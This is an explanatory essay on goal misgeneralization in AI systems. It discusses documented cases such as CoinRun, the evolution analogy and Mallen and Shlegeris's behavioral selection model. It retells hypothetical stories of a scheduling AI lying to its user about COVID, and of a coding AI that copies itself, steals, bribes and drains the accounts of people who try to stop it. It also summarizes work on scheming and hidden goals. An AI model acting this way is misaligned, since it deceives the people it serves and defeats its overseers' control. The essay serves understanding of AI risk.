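A system that pursues the wrong concept of happiness is a kind of near miss, although a disastrous one, while a system with a balance of unrelated drives is a case of gross divergence. Knowing what humans mean by happiness would not make a system pursue it, but Soares fears that people who think only of the first case will expect a smarter system to correct its goal because it will know what they mean.

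The documented cases divide between the two, though few fit either description exactly.

| Case | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Balance of drives | Running right has nothing to do with coins |
| Cheese anywhere in the corner region | Balance of drives | Separate pulls toward cheese and corner |
| Yellow line | Wrong concept | Many agents pursued a line bright in one color grid |
| Keys, shields | Either | A missing condition, or too much weight on a useful step |
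| Trees | Wrong concept | Chopping did earn the reward, but the agent ignored regrowth |
| Following the partner | Balance of drives | Imitation has nothing to do with the order of the spheres |
| Needless questions, shoplifting advice, unanswerable problems | Wrong concept | A rule without its exception |
| Always option A | Balance of drives | The letter has nothing to do with the problem |

The CoinRun agent and the imitating agent each seem to have had one dominant drive. The mouse is a better example of a balance between drives, but one of its two drives was toward the cheese, as its designers intended. No case clearly shows several drives that were all unrelated to the intended goal but together looked like it. That may be because a maze has too few things in it to support such a set of drives.

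The wrong concepts were also fairly harmless, because the systems had no extreme options. Gopher could ask "What's 6?" but could not lock anyone up. The woodcutting agent came closest to what Soares describes, because its growing skill led it to destroy the forest.

One commenter on Soares's essay, who had worked on Langosco and colleagues' definition, argued that the opiate case isn't goal misgeneralization. If the designers reward happiness and the prisoners are happy, the system is still doing well by its reward, so the reward was wrong. Another commenter doubted that one wrong goal can be sharply distinguished from a mixture of drives, because what counts as a single goal depends on the describer's concepts.

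The keys example supports this second objection, because "collect keys even when chests don't need them" and "value both keys and chests" sound like different failures but describe much the same behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Still, some descriptions predict more behavior than others, as they did for the mouse with two pulls.

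### Evolution as a precedent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares support the expectation of gross divergence with an analogy to human evolution. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the book and its critics, retells their story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that natural selection has favored only survival and reproduction, so humans will choose food only for nutrition and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects humans to have various drives that merely accompanied reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food.

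The second alien is right. Humans now understand what natural selection favored, and they still eat sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, and use contraception. In the earlier essay, Soares argues that the concept of genetic fitness never drove humans, so this behavior doesn't come from misunderstanding it.

The book also describes Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight users so that they keep paying. Delighted users satisfy Mink's eventual preferences only moderately, much as berries satisfy a human taste for sweetness. Once Mink is powerful, its favorite conversation might be a string of gibberish. Yudkowsky and Soares think the link between Mink's training goal and its eventual preferences would be too complicated to predict.

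By the three yardsticks, evolution is a less clear precedent than it first appears. A liking for sugar is conceptually far from passing on genes, but Kokotajlo suggests that wanting children and grandchildren is fairly close. For most of human history, these drives also led to much the same behavior as pursuing the goal would have. Billions of people are alive today, so humans as a species have not failed at reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that contraception is recent and that humans have only begun to change their surroundings to suit themselves.

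Critics object to comparing AI training with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, points out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so these critics expect the result to be far more predictable. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, also quoted there, instead compares training with the way each person learns values during life. The reviewer still considers the evolution analogy relevant, because training on human feedback often has two levels as well. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the AI system on that model's scores.

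According to the reviewer, the book doesn't seem to mention CoinRun, although the experiment is relevant to this dispute. The training algorithm could adjust every parameter of the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to run to the right. Precise control didn't prevent the error because nothing in the training levels revealed it. That control did make the error easy to fix once somebody had found it, whereas evolution has no quick way to correct the human taste for sucralose.

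Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that goals compatible with human flourishing are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. *Counting arguments provide no evidence of AI doom*, another essay quoted in the review, replies that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Infinitely many curves pass through a given set of points, and almost all are useless for predicting the next point, yet large trained networks usually predict well. The documented cases partly support this reply. Of all the rules that would have earned reward, the agents tended to learn simple ones, based on a direction, a corner or a letter, though these were often not the rules intended.

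*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also objects that the odd behavior of current AI systems looks human, not alien. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that later training selects and refines the Assistant, one of the characters a language model has learned to imitate. This is much like Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment.

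In one test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips." They find it extremely implausible that any of the model's later training encouraged this. The model probably took the goal from familiar stories about AI. Such a goal would be nowhere near the intended one, but a reader of those stories might well have guessed it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior its character explains, and whether the underlying network could have aims of its own.

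### How a close proxy could become disastrous

Shah and colleagues use two hypothetical stories to show how the consequences of a proxy goal could change as a system becomes more capable. In the first, the scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic has learned to arrange Alice's meetings in restaurants rather than wherever she prefers. Alice asks for a video call because she would rather not get sick. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at Thai Noodle, then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. She believes it and agrees to go.

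The assistant's behavior stays close to the intended goal before the pandemic and strays far from it during the pandemic, whether or not the assistant is persuasive. But the harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only book tables, Alice loses a minute canceling the reservation. If it has the same proxy goal but can lie convincingly, it may damage her health.

In the second story, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. During training, human programmers compare its requests and favor those that better implement the feature they asked for. Somebody merges the good requests into the program by clicking a button. The system learns to pursue these clicks, and for a long time the best way to get them is to write useful code.

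Later in the story, the AI gains internet access and a better understanding of its own situation. It hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to merge pull requests regardless of what they contain. It also empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" and don't expect it to happen as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

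For the scheduler, the pandemic makes the two goals conflict more often, and skill at persuasion makes each conflict more harmful. The coding system causes both changes itself, because it creates the situations in which a click no longer means that the code is good. The woodcutting agent did something similar on a small scale when it chopped down trees until none were left. CoinRun can't show this effect, because the agent can't move the coin, however skillfully it runs right.

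How close a proxy goal is to the intended one may matter less here than how much it takes to satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that unintended preferences are dangerous when circumventing the developers' control is the best way to fulfill them, but not inherently dangerous if developers can satisfy them with few resources. The essay compares them to human hunger, which does not quite match what natural selection optimized for but is now relatively cheap to satisfy. A coding system with the goal of getting one click per request might be satisfied once a person clicked, while one with the goal of getting as many clicks as possible would never be.

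### Which goals training is likely to produce

Forecasts of what goals advanced AI systems will have rely partly on small experiments. Kokotajlo illustrates proxies with a mouse trained with cheese in the corner region, which could have learned any of three rules: get the cheese, go to the corner and then get the cheese, or get cheese in the corner but avoid it elsewhere. All three would have worked in training. Kokotajlo attributes the mouse learning the second rule to inductive bias, and says that predicting which concepts a network will most easily learn as goals is more an art than a science. But the second rule exaggerates the problem, since Mini and colleagues' mouse, after this kind of training, usually fetched the cheese even when it was outside the corner region.

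Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave estimates of 80%, 90% and 80% for the chance that an advanced system would pursue different goals in different circumstances, as the mouse did on a small scale.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, had to choose one goal for the AI systems in *AI 2027*, its scenario of how advanced AI might develop. It supposed that the systems would come to value aims that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources, for their own sake. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any exact goal one names will be unlikely.

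Someone can be unsure which goal a system will have and still be confident that it will be a bad one. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a person who can't predict the winning lottery number but is sure they don't have it. The comparison holds if good goals are as rare among the likely results of training as winning tickets are in a lottery. Grace denies that they are that rare.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) reason from how training works. Reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of a network that lead to rewarded behavior, so they ask which motives it would strengthen most. A desire for reward is one candidate. Another is almost any long-term goal in a system that behaves well in training to gain influence later, which they call scheming. A "kludge" of narrower motives could be strengthened just as much if each earned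 reward in some part of training. The motives developers intend are at a disadvantage if the reward is flawed, because a system can then sometimes score higher by disobeying.

The motive that scores highest in training may not be the one a model ends up with, because training stops well short of perfect behavior and the text the model was first trained on still influences it. Simpler motives may also have an advantage.

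The documented agents most resemble kludges, since they had neither a concept of reward nor a plan for after training. Mallen and Shlegeris think more varied training would select against a highly piecemeal kludge, because such a kludge has no ready response to a new kind of situation, whereas a system that seeks reward can work out what to do. This weakens the most encouraging result of the small experiments. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because "move right" no longer earned full reward, while pursuing the coin still did. In a system that understood its training, "seek reward" and "behave well until training ends" would also earn full reward in the new levels, so varied training could remove the simple proxy without producing the intended goal.

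In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen writes that a kludge tuned to its training is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. If so, the proxies most like the documented ones are among the less dangerous kinds, however strange they look. Mallen also regrets not making it clearer that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Future AI systems with better memory and communication may revise their values as people do, by thinking and talking to one another, whereas an agent that has learned to run right does not reflect on its goal.
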